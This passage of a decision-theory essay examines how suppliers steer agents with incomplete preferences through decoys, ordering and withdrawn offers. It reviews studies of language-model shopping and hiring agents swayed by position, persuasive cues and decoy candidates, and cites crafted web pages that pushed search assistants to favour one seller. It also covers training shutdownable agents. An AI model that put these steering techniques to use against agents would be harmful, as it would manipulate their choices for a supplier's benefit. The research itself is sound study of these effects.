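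The prohibition would make sense if the agent had known that a would follow, because refusing a⁺ and then taking a leaves the agent with a when it could have had the better a⁺. But the agent may have refused a⁺ without knowing that a would follow, and a⁺ is no longer available. The agent now has only a and b to choose from, and it would have been free to choose either if it had never seen a⁺.

Offering a⁺ first doesn't always help a supplier of b. An agent that refuses a⁺ must then refuse every offer of a, so if it decides by tossing a coin, it keeps b half the time. If only one offer of a is coming, the agent would keep b half the time anyway. The tactic helps when rivals will make several offers. An agent that tosses a new coin for each of three offers of a keeps b only one time in eight, but offering a⁺ first raises that chance to one half.

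The supplier has more control over an agent that keeps its default when it has no preference and also remembers what it has turned down. Such an agent always refuses a⁺ while it holds b, so the supplier can offer a⁺ without risk of having to supply it. Suppose b then expires, leaving the agent with s unless it chooses from {a, c}. Both options dominate s, and an agent without a memory could take either. This agent cannot take a because it has turned down a⁺, so it takes c. The supplier has steered it to c by offering a⁺ while it held b, even though a was still available.

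To sell x from a later menu, a supplier needs to eliminate each undominated rival y. It can do so by offering something that dominates y but not x when the agent will refuse it. In {a, b, c}, it can eliminate a and b by offering a⁺ and b⁺ while the agent holds c. If c then expires and the supplier offers it again alongside a and b, the agent must take c again. The supplier can't eliminate a⁺ or b⁺ this way, because none of the seven options dominates them.

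The rule can even forbid every option on a menu. Suppose the agent refuses a⁺ and b⁺ while it holds c, and c then expires for good. If the new menu is {a, b}, the rule forbids both, and the agent falls back on s, which ranks below both a and b in every model. A workable rule therefore needs an exception for such menus.

Petersen found the same restriction when new options appear over time, and needed a similar exception. He extends DSM to that case with a rule called *Global-DSM*, under which the agent never picks an option if it knew that it could have had a better one before. If a strictly better option was available earlier, the agent may have to choose one incomparable option over another. Petersen treats this as a consequence of the agent's ignorance, and notes that agents with complete preferences can also have regrets about options they discover too late. A supplier can deliberately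 cause this ignorance by deciding when the agent learns about each option.

Petersen's limit on trammelling gives little protection here. It guarantees that the agent can choose freely among the options that are each the best in their comparability class, which are a⁺, b⁺ and c in the example. The supplier can show a⁺ and b⁺ only when the agent will refuse them, then withdraw both before the agent chooses between a and b, a choice the guarantee does not cover. The agent's preferences do not depend on the menu, as Thornley's 2024 argument requires, but its choice now depends on offers that are no longer available.

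An agent could instead remember only the options it has held, and refuse anything worse than one of those. After giving up a for b, it would still refuse a⁻. If it turned down a⁺ while holding b, it could later take a, because it never held a⁺. But it might then end with a, which is the kind of missed gain that DSM is meant to prevent. Once the agent has refused a⁺, no rule can both let it take a and ensure that it never ends with something worse than an offer it turned down.

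## When it is reasonable to let the menu matter, and whether steering does harm

A menu can affect a choice for good reasons, which the earlier examples left out by holding the scores fixed. In those examples, an agent that takes a only because a⁻ is on the menu, or refuses a only because it once turned down a⁺, seems inconsistent because nothing about a or b has changed.

### Menus that inform and menus that change the act

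Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known case in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he has doubts about this one and asks for salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he switches to steak because he thinks a kitchen serving such dishes must be good. He chooses salmon from the menu of two dishes but steak from the menu of four, which violates contraction.

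Some invented numbers show why the switch makes sense. Suppose the steak is worth 10 to him if the kitchen is good and 0 if it is bad, while the salmon is worth 6 either way. If he thinks good and bad kitchens are equally likely, the steak has an expected value of 5, so he orders salmon. Now suppose that 60% of good kitchens serve snails, but only 20% of bad ones do. When he hears about the snails, he should raise his estimate of the chance that the kitchen is good to 75%. The steak's expected value is then 7.5, which is more than the salmon's 6.

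Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, adds cases of this kind and others in which the menu gives the chooser no new information. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but leave if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu gives them information about the host. A polite guest might take an apple when two are left in the bowl, but not when there is only one. She knows just as much about the apples in both cases, but taking the last one deprives somebody else. Removing options can also change what an act means. A person who eats nothing may be fasting if there is food in the house, but if there is none, she is going hungry.

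Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". Nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser values or is trying to do. Contraction is therefore a reasonable requirement only when the menu carries no information and does not change the nature of the acts it offers.

The guest did not violate contraction if taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, but redescribing the options in this way could explain away any violation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if every feature of a decision goes into the description of the options, each option appears in only one decision, and no choice provides guidance about any other. They suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when somebody else made the decision, as a car's colour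 would, and as part of the act of choosing if it would change.

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may reasonably care about how a choice comes about and who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host showed him to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to claim it himself.

The decoy in the seven-option example fits none of these cases. The agent knows all the scores, so it learns nothing about a or b from a⁻, and taking a is the same act with or without a⁻ on the menu. Even so, using a⁻ to settle the choice is not irrational. Sen notes that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He uses the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better, though eating either would be better than starving. An agent in that position needs some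 way to pick, and "take the one that beats something" is no less permissible than a coin toss. This rule's weakness is that a supplier can decide which option beats something.

### When the supplier expects the menu to be read

Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, applies the restaurant reasoning to shops. When buyers know less than sellers, they can draw sensible conclusions from what is on sale, and this can produce some patterns that look like unstable preferences, including the compromise effect and a reluctance to buy from very large ranges. A first-time tent buyer may not know how much waterproofing she needs. If she thinks her needs are typical and that the shop stocks what its customers want, the middle of the range is a good guess. A small range can be informative too, since a shop with room for only three flavours will probably stock popular ones.

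This gives a buyer a reason to take a middle option, but the seven-option agent has no such reason. That agent takes c from {a, b, c} under minimax regret, although a coin toss between a and b has better expected scores than c under both models. The tent buyer takes the middle option because the range has changed her estimate of how well each tent suits her.

There is some evidence that buyers make inferences like this. Bertini and Wathieu report three controlled experiments and a natural experiment in which people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when they saw them among many alternatives instead of a few. Their suggested explanation is that buyers take a crowded range as a sign that other people care about small differences, and so give quality more weight themselves. The buyers' inference is sound if the range is crowded because customers keep buying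 all of it, but less sound if one seller has filled the shelf to create this impression.

In Kamenica's model, sellers respond to what buyers infer from their product ranges. They may introduce a premium loss leader, an expensive product of excessive quality meant to raise demand for the others. *Optimal Product Line Design When Consumers Exhibit Choice Set-Dependent Preferences* likewise treats each product's effect on the appeal of the rest as something for the seller to manage when planning the range. But a range designed with buyers' inferences in mind doesn't always mislead them. In Kamenica's equilibrium, buyers understand the sellers' incentives and allow for them.

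In the restaurant example, when 20% of bad kitchens serve snails, a diner who orders steak whenever he sees snails, and salmon otherwise, averages 6.6, compared with 6 if he always orders salmon. Suppose bad kitchens then learn that listing snails helps them sell steak, and list them as often as good kitchens do. Seeing snails no longer helps him tell good kitchens from bad ones. A diner who knows this goes back to salmon and gets 6, while one who still orders steak when he sees snails averages 5.4. The diner's inference remains useful if snails are hard to keep and cook, because fewer bad kitchens will copy the menu, but it is of little use if a kitchen can list snails and say they have just run out.

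Learning from the menu is therefore reasonable only if the agent has a roughly correct idea of how the supplier put the menu together. The agent should also drop the inference when that idea changes. If the man discovers that the waiter was reading from another restaurant's menu, he should go back to salmon. An agent that still takes a after learning that a⁻ was added at random was not inferring anything from a⁻.

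### The argument that steering does no harm

Now suppose that the agent has learned nothing from the menu and has believed nothing false. It would have taken b, but the supplier added a⁻ and it took a instead. Since it had no preference between a and b, it is hard to see what it has lost. The argument that it has lost nothing has three premises:

1. Steering harms an agent only if the agent ends up with something worse than it would otherwise have had.
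2. One option is worse for this agent than another only if the other dominates it.
3. Option b does not dominate a.
4. Therefore, steering the agent from b to a does not harm it.

This argument does not show that all steering is harmless. If a supplier gets the agent to take b when it would have taken b⁺, the third premise is false. Two moves that are harmless separately can also cause a loss together, as in a money pump, when the agent is steered from a⁺ to b and then from b to a.

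The second premise is doubtful if the models are competing estimates of the same thing, because one of them may be right. Suppose both estimate how many years machines a and b will last. If model 2 is correct, a lasts 3 years and b lasts 8, so an agent steered to a loses 5 years. If model 1 is correct, the agent gains 4 years. Steering can therefore harm the agent even though it could not have known which model was correct.

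The expected harm then depends on what the supplier knows and wants. Suppose each model is right half the time. An agent that tosses a coin between a and b gets 5.75 years on average. If a supplier always steers it to a, it gets 5.5, which is only slightly worse. But a supplier that knows which model is right, and earns more from machines that wear out early, can steer the agent to b when model 1 is right and to a when model 2 is, which lowers the average to 3.5. A supplier with the same knowledge and the opposite interest could raise it to 8. This reply fails if the models stand for different values, such as cost and safety, because then neither model is correct.

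The second premise may also fail when the agent acts for somebody else, as an adviser does, because the client may be able to rank a against b when the adviser cannot. Suppose the client gives model 1 a weight of 0.4 and model 2 a weight of 0.6. She values b at 6.4 and a at 5, so she loses 1.4 when a supplier steers her adviser to a. If her weight on model 1 were above 5/9, she would gain from the same steering. The adviser has no complaint of its own in either case.

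### Harmless choices with a dominated total

A further reply accepts the argument for each single choice and denies that it covers a series. Suppose a default-keeping agent faces {a, b, c} a hundred times, with c as the default each time. It takes c every time. Each choice is undominated, but the totals are not:

| Choices | Total under model 1 | Total under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| c 100 times | 500 | 500 |
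| a 50 times and b 50 times | 600 | 550 |

Both models score the second series higher. Even over two rounds, choosing c twice totals (10, 10), while choosing a and b once each totals (12, 11).

The harm need not come from any one supplier. A hundred different suppliers could each set c as the default once, and each could truthfully say that its default left the agent with an undominated option. An agent that planned the whole series would see the problem, but an agent will miss it if it compares only the options in front of it.

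This reply assumes that scores add up across choices, as money spent and hours saved do. If a model only ranks outcomes, as some moral theories do, its scores have no meaningful total. Even when the scores are meaningful, a sum is sometimes the wrong way to combine them. Suppose only the lowest score in the series matters under each model, as it might for someone who must never fall below a certain income. Taking c every time then gives (5, 5) and the mixture gives (4, 3), so the steady default is better under both models.

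### Judging harm from choices alone

An outsider often knows what an agent chose but not how its models score the options. Bernheim and Rangel built their welfare criterion for this situation. They describe each decision as a menu and the conditions of choice, such as the order of the options, the time, or which option is labeled "status quo". The criterion treats option x as better than y only if x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, meaning that the agent never takes y when x is available, under any of the conditions that the analyst counts.

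An agent that takes a in some settings and b in others has not unambiguously chosen either over the other, so on this criterion, steering it from b to a does not make it worse off. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if each set of conditions brings out a different utility function, and every menu can occur under every set of conditions, then x is unambiguously chosen over y exactly when all the functions score x strictly higher. The criterion agrees with the no-harm argument because unanimity among the "selves" that different settings bring out corresponds to unanimity among models.

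Under this criterion, no option on a menu is a strict improvement on the one the agent chooses, provided the choice is made under conditions that count. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property distinguishes between more options. They also show that the criterion contains no cycles, as long as the analyst counts at least one choice from every finite menu.

However, the criterion is poor at detecting steering because it respects every choice. An agent that tosses coins can end up with b from {a, b, b⁺} if the supplier makes it compare a with b⁺ first. If the analyst counts that result, b⁺ is no longer unambiguously chosen over b, so the criterion no longer shows a loss. A similar problem arises with a deferring agent, which takes nothing from {a, b} and ends up with s. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is one other flavour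 and nothing when there are thirty. They accept that either strawberry or nothing might be best for her. But a and b score above s in both of the deferring agent's models, so anyone who can read the models knows that the agent has done badly. Green and Hojman's rival proposal, which Bernheim and Rangel contrast with their own, measures welfare by unanimity among the conflicting preferences behind the choices and would count this as a loss.

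Bernheim and Rangel's own remedy is to leave out decisions in which the agent was wrong about what it was choosing from, because it overlooked an option, forgot something, or misjudged the consequences. They define a mistake as a choice made in such conditions that contradicts choices made in better ones. They give the example of an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right, a choice nobody takes as evidence that the visitor wanted to be hit.

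This standard distinguishes some of the supplier's moves from others. If a shop doesn't stock b, the buyer correctly sees a short menu, and the analyst can infer nothing about b from her choice of a. If the shop has b but lets her think it has sold out, she is mistaken about the menu, and the analyst should discard her choice. If the shop adds a visible decoy, she sees a, b and a⁻ as they are, so the analyst should count her choice of a, and also her choice of b on another day.

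Bernheim and Rangel object to resolving the conflict by going with whatever the agent chooses most often. There are many ways to count, since anyone can multiply trivial variations of a setting. The objection is stronger when a supplier controls the settings, because a website that lists option a first a thousand times will produce a thousand choices of a. Asking the agent which menu it would like to choose from doesn't settle the matter either. Bernheim and Rangel treat that as one more choice, made under its own conditions, with no special authority over the others.

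### When an offer becomes manipulation

Steering can be objectionable even if it leaves the agent no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Critics of nudges (small changes in presentation meant to improve choices) often grant that the nudges work and leave people better off.

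Philosophers agree less on what manipulation is. Some identify it with influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, others with trickery, and others with pressure short of coercion. Joseph Raz distinguished it from interference with a person's options, writing that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On that view, withholding b is not manipulation, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Adding a decoy might be manipulation, because it leaves a and b available and influences how the agent chooses between them.

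Three more specific accounts of manipulation differ on which of a supplier's moves count as manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Michael Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the target. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or misplaced attention. The table applies these accounts to four cases.

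| Supplier's move | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Induced mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small shop stocks a but not b | no | no | no |
| A shop adds a⁻ to sell a instead of b | yes, unless its purpose is obvious | yes | only if the buyer concludes that a is better than b |
| A website lists a first because its maker paid | yes, unless labelled | yes | only if the buyer takes first place as a recommendation |
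| A restaurant lists snails it never serves | yes | yes | yes |

The decoy is the hardest case for an agent with incomplete preferences. If a and b are both permissible, the agent makes no mistake by taking a, so Noggle's account may not apply. Massimo Renzo's account does better. He counts it as manipulation to interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons so that they fall short, and people can fall short by doing something acceptable for the wrong reason. An agent who takes a over b because a beats a⁻ does this, since beating a⁻ is no reason to prefer a to b. But the complaint can be weak. If the agent would otherwise have tossed a coin, the supplier has replaced one arbitrary method with another, and the objection must be that the supplier chose the method for its own benefit.

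Even clear manipulation is not always wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most philosophers would allow this, though many think a less manipulative method would be better if one were available. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts much of the tact that eases ordinary social life as manipulation.

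Suppliers can also argue that they cannot avoid influencing the agent, since some option has to come first on a list and something has to happen if the agent does nothing. Defenders of nudges have argued on these grounds that choosing the arrangement deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A man on his way to a job interview is on an underground train so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He recognises a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, a website has to list either a or b first, but that doesn't justify putting a first because its maker paid.

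## Language-model agents choosing from menus that others supply

A language model that shops, hires or invests for someone usually chooses from a menu that a third party has written. Several research teams have edited such menus and recorded how the models' choices changed. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a program that edits each page of a shopping website before an AI agent reads it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the best product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the same pairs of products.

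### Order

In the main experiment, the two products came from the same category but could differ by up to 10 points in percentage rating and 50% in price. Listing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 percentage points more likely to choose it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely. Order had no statistically significant effect on 13 of the other 15 models. The effect on people was 4 points, which was not significant either.

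Order mattered more when the products were harder to tell apart. When products had equal ratings, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, and all of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they saw second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the penalty for coming first grew from 14 points, which was not significant, to 51 points when ratings and prices were both equal. Cherep and colleagues did not test people on matched pairs, so these larger effects have no human comparison. In a smaller experiment with 20 sets of three products, all six models tested were less likely to choose the first product, by 16 to 37 points, although the smallest effect was not significant.

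A supplier therefore can't assume that listing an option first makes an agent more likely to choose it. The first position would help a supplier selling to GPT-4.1 Nano but hurt one selling to Claude 3.5 Haiku, just as it helps with an agent that keeps its default and hurts with one that tosses a coin in each round.

Some models favour one position even when the options are identical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and standard deviations, answering with a single letter. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the models still chose one letter almost every time. GPT-4o's average symmetry score corresponds to a 99.5% to 0.5% split, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a 58% to 42% split. They point out that this bias costs the investor nothing, because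 both answers lead to the same portfolio. It could matter a great deal if the same bias settles choices between options that the agent cannot compare.

The price difference that position can outweigh depends on how strongly the model responds to price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two identical products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, every model nearly always chose the first product. For the models that responded strongly to price, a premium of at most 3.2% cancelled the advantage of coming first, so order mattered mainly when prices were equal or nearly so. The premium needed was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and for Llama 3.1 8B.

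### Persuasive cues

A seller can also add a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to its listing. This changes the agent's information or the wording rather than the menu, but sellers can combine it with any of the four menu moves. In ABxLab's main experiment, such cues raised the chance of choosing a product by 31 percentage points for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 10 for people. With ratings and prices equal, the effects rose to 62 points for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4. A claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, had the largest effect.

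Buecheler and colleagues argue that these percentages can hide how strong a cue is, because once a model chooses the product every time, a stronger cue can't raise the rate. They therefore measured the extra price that cancels each cue, over 113,472 trials in which position and cue were balanced across two otherwise matched products. The next table gives some results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

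| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Extra price that cancels the cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the rival | 72% | 22.3% |

The scarcity claim won more often than the claim about buyers keeping the product, but a far smaller price difference outweighed it. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six product pairs in each of two categories. Estimates for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones.

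Some of these responses look like reasonable inference. GPT-4o accepted a coffee machine costing about 22% more if suitable experts recommended it, but only about 2% more if "audio experts" did. But the sentences about keeping and returning the product both state the same fact, so a model that judged only the information would have no reason to pay more for one wording than the other.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, varied the description of the buyer's situation rather than the product. In a benchmark of 140,000 trials, twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday goods. Before the question, the model read a cue suggesting that the purchase was either for pleasure, such as a recent reward that justified a treat, or for a practical purpose, such as routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose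 the premium version after a cue suggesting pleasure.

The benchmark tests a theory in which people first decide what kind of purchase they face and then give more weight to quality or to price. The models' choices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the weights they gave to quality and price often didn't. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of combinations of model and cue. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to cues, and having models write out their reasoning did not reliably help.

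In the seven smaller models that Sun and colleagues examined for this, cues had the most effect where the model was least certain without them. In ABxLab, order also mattered most where models were least certain. These results suggest that a seller gains most from a cue when the rest of the menu leaves the choice open, whatever the reason.

These experiments hold the seller's behaviour fixed, but real sellers can adapt. Buecheler and colleagues measured nine cues on GPT-4o, then retested the strongest, and its effect was 13 percentage points larger than the average cue's. They also cite simulated bargaining in which AI sellers got higher prices by opening with an extreme offer. In another study they cite, an attack on commercial search assistants used crafted web pages to promote one seller's products over its competitors'. As more sellers used the attack, the assistants recommended every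 product less often.

### Decoys, middle options and duplicates

Direct tests of decoys on language models predate the work on web agents. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models' choices between two products with and without a decoy. It found an attraction effect, according to *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024).

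Valkanova and Yordanov then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as recruiters for six jobs. In one task, a nursing candidate had 3 years' experience of clinical decisions and 6 of patient care, and her rival had 6 and 3. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, so the first candidate dominated it and the rival did not. Averaged over all orders of the candidates, adding a decoy raised the chance of choosing the candidate who dominated it in all six jobs with GPT-3.5, and significantly in five of the six with GPT-4 Turbo. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, an effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help. Warning the model about decoys did not remove the effect.

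The study measured the candidate's absolute share, so the result violates regularity. Human studies with realistic products often found no such violation. A third candidate worse than both others had little influence, as partial dominance and the Borda count would predict. Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. An old CV left in the database could have the same effect by accident.

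The study also found signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4, and weaker signs in GPT-3.5. Adding a candidate with 1 and 8 years' experience put the candidate with 3 and 6 years in the middle and made GPT-4 more likely to choose her. When the added candidate was instead the most balanced of the three, the candidate with 3 and 6 years was chosen much less often.

Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the two original ones. The models they tested kept nearly the same order of preference, but the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other often changed. GPT-4o's average stability score of 0.301 corresponds to a change in odds by a factor of about 5.6. Llama 3.1 8B was the most stable, with a score that corresponds to a change of about 17%. A large change in odds can reflect only a small change in behaviour. If a model goes from choosing an option 99% of the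 time to choosing it 95% of the time, its odds fall by a factor of about five. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a supplier could not use it to tell which portfolio the extra option helps.

Random variation can make odds look less stable than they are. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, allowed for this by running every menu twice and subtracting the variation between the runs. They made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The tasks, such as sorting a bank customer's message into the right category, had correct answers, so they tested judgment rather than preference.

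Adding any option to a menu of two changed the odds by more than random variation. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, which is a similarity effect, not an attraction effect. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have fallen to about 0.49 if Jev had treated the paraphrase as a new option as strong as the original. Adding a near-duplicate of one answer therefore takes little probability from the other answer in Jev. It took much more in Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately. Kev-4B's result was close to that of an agent choosing at random among its undominated options.

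Jev was more vulnerable to long menus. With 255 options, the odds between the two original answers typically changed by a factor of about 2.8, and irrelevant options tended to shift them toward the wrong answer. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the scores almost independent of the menu, but picking the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

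| Experiment | Models tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Valkanova and Yordanov | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo | decoys, middle options |
| Cherep and colleagues | 17, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | order, cues, prices, ratings |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 | order, an option worse than both others |
| Sun and colleagues | 12, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | cues about the buyer |
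| Buecheler and colleagues | Jev and eight others, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | cues, prices, order |
| Rajput and colleagues | Jev, with two small models for comparison | similar, duplicate and irrelevant options |

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in October 2026. The evidence on decoys like a⁻ comes from the oldest models in the table.

### Ties, gaps and noise

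A model can respond to a menu in all these ways without having incomplete preferences. Llama 3.1 8B took the first product in about 97% of trials in the price audit, which suggests a response habit rather than a judgment about headphones. A model may also learn from human text to choose as people do. Sun and colleagues' finding of a mismatch in the weights on price and quality is evidence against close imitation of people, but not against superficial imitation. One precaution is to write test questions that the model cannot have seen in training, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) does for attraction and compromise effects in models built to predict particular people's choices.

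Another possibility, suggested by Sun and colleagues, is that models use the cues to infer what the buyer wants. Someone who mentions a well-earned treat, for example, may well want the better jam. ABxLab's instructions didn't specify the buyer's priorities either. When Cherep and colleagues told the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of cues almost disappeared, and other stated priorities also dominated the choice. The agent may therefore have relied on cues because it was told too little about what the user wanted, like an adviser who knows too little about a client.

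The hiring experiment is also harder to interpret because the prompt made the two qualifications equally important. The two nursing candidates each had 9 years' experience in total, so a recruiter who adds up the years would rank them equally. If the decoy only broke that tie, its effect is not evidence of incomplete preferences.

The models also could not show a gap in their preferences by declining to choose, because every task required an answer. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Amazon's Nova Pro from their main results because it gave no usable answer in 21% of trials. Those failures may have been formatting errors, but they might have counted as choices to defer in an experiment that allowed deferral. Buchanan and Foster report a "completeness" score close to 1 for most models, but it measures only whether the model answers with one of the permitted letters.

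### The improvement test

A better test comes from the small-improvement argument. If a model chooses a and b equally often, a researcher can offer it a⁺ against b, and a⁺ against a, many times and in both orders. The next table shows how often different agents would choose the first option named in each pair, averaged over the two orders.

| Agent | a against b | a⁺ against b | a⁺ against a |
|---|---|---|---|
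| Finds a and b equally good, chooses without error | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Has complete preferences, chooses with random error | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Has a gap between a and b, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Has a gap between a and b, takes the first listed | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ignores the options, takes the first listed | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second row uses the logit model, the standard model of noisy choice, with an improvement large enough for the agent to choose a⁺ over a three times in four. Odds multiply in this model, so if the agent chooses a⁺ over a at odds of 3 to 1 and is equally likely to choose a or b, it also chooses a⁺ over b at odds of 3 to 1. A gap breaks this rule, because the improvement raises the odds of choosing a⁺ only against a.

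An even split that survives the improvement is therefore not enough, because the last agent in the table also produces one. Buecheler and colleagues likewise warn against reading a 50% share as indifference. The test also needs the third comparison to show that the model responds to the improvement at all, and separate results for each order to show whether position determines the choice.

The test can suggest a gap in preferences where there is none. Similar options are often easier to compare than different ones, so an agent with complete preferences might see at once that a⁺ beats a and still waver between a⁺ and b. Larger improvements can help tell the two cases apart. An agent with complete preferences should choose the improved option more and more often as it gets better, whereas an agent with a gap should stay near 50% over a range of improvements, much as Bewley's agent neither buys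 nor sells over a range of prices. The test can also miss a gap. If the agent always settles the choice between a and b by following model 1, it takes a every time and looks as if it prefers a.

Parts of this test already exist. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the cheaper one 99% of the time, GPT-4o mini 65% and Nova Micro 56%. A 10% discount would therefore be a good improvement for testing GPT-4o but a poor one for Nova Micro, whose choices would stay near 50% whatever its preferences. The test still needs the same discount applied to one of two products that differ in some other important way. The audit's price for each cue can't replace that comparison, because the price at which the average share passes 50% doesn't show whether the share stayed near 50% over a range of prices.

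The portfolio experiment gives some evidence against wide gaps. For the seven models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read, a single exchange rate between return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log odds. This formula would fit poorly for an agent that chose at random unless one option was better on both return and risk, because its odds would stay even over a wide range of trade-offs. The models could still have a narrow gap around even odds, and the result covers only one-letter answers about two numbers.

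Their estimates also show why the size of the improvement matters. Suppose a model is evenly split between two portfolios, and the expected return of one rises from 10% to 11%. By the formula, Qwen 3 14B would then choose the improved portfolio about 64% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B only about 51%. Llama would stay nearly evenly split even though its estimated preferences are complete.

### Training agents to keep gaps

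Developers can train a model to have complete preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the odds that a chosen utility function implies, once for an investor who hardly minds risk and once for a more cautious one. They report that the model's choices closely matched both targets. An operator could use the same method to close a gap in a model's preferences that a menu's supplier might exploit.

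Thornley's shutdown proposal needs the opposite kind of training. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents, not language models, to collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent could choose a longer run by pressing a button that delayed its shutdown. Its reward fell when it repeated a run length within the same series of runs. Since the agent could not tell which runs had come before, its best policy was to choose the length at random.

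A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a series has two runs, each worth 1, and the second is worth only 0.9 if it has the same length as the first. An agent that chooses the longer run with probability p repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², so its expected total is

2 − 0.1[p² + (1 − p)²],

which is highest when p is 1/2.

Thornley and co-authors measured the agent's lack of preference between lengths by the entropy of its choices, which is also highest when the agent chooses each length equally often. They measured usefulness by the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it chose. Agents trained this way scored well on both.

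High entropy alone would not distinguish a gap from a tie, but the two measures together come closer to the improvement test. An agent that collects as many coins as it can at each length responds to improvements within a length. If it also splits evenly between lengths when one offers more coins, the extra coins have not settled that choice.

Whether training produces that result depends on how the designer scores the coins. In the simplified case, suppose the longer run is worth 1.05 instead of 1, with the same 10% reduction for repeating a length. The best policy then chooses the longer run about 73% of the time. If the advantage exceeds about 11%, the agent should always choose the longer run. The designer can prevent this by scoring each run against the best possible result for its length, so that extra coins in the longer run do not make that length more rewarding.

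The grid world determined which lengths the agent could choose, and no supplier added a decoy, withheld an option or made a series of offers. An agent's choices could stay evenly split on one menu but shift when someone adds a slightly worse version of the longer run. Testing this would mean repeating the improvement test with and without the extra option, and then letting the supplier choose the order.

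## Choice rules and tests that limit steering

A designer might want an agent that takes exactly one option from every menu, ignores the order of the options, and never changes its choice when the supplier removes an option it would not have taken. Any agent that meets all three conditions chooses as if it had a complete ranking of the options, even if its models rank them differently from one another.

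### Why consistent single choices imply a ranking

Suppose an agent takes exactly one option, c(A), from each menu A. Contraction means that if c(A) = x and removing options other than x from A leaves menu B, then c(B) = x. According to *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), Sen showed in 1971 that an agent satisfies this condition exactly when it has a strict, complete and transitive ranking and always takes the highest-ranked option available.

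The proof builds the ranking from the agent's choices. The option the agent takes from the full set ranks first, the option it takes after that one is removed ranks second, and so on until no options are left. Let x be the highest-ranked option in any menu A. When the agent took x during this process, every other option in A was still available, because x ranks above them all. The agent therefore took x from a menu that contains all of A, so by contraction it also takes x from A. Conversely, an agent that always takes the highest-ranked option satisfies contraction, since removing lower options leaves the top one in place.

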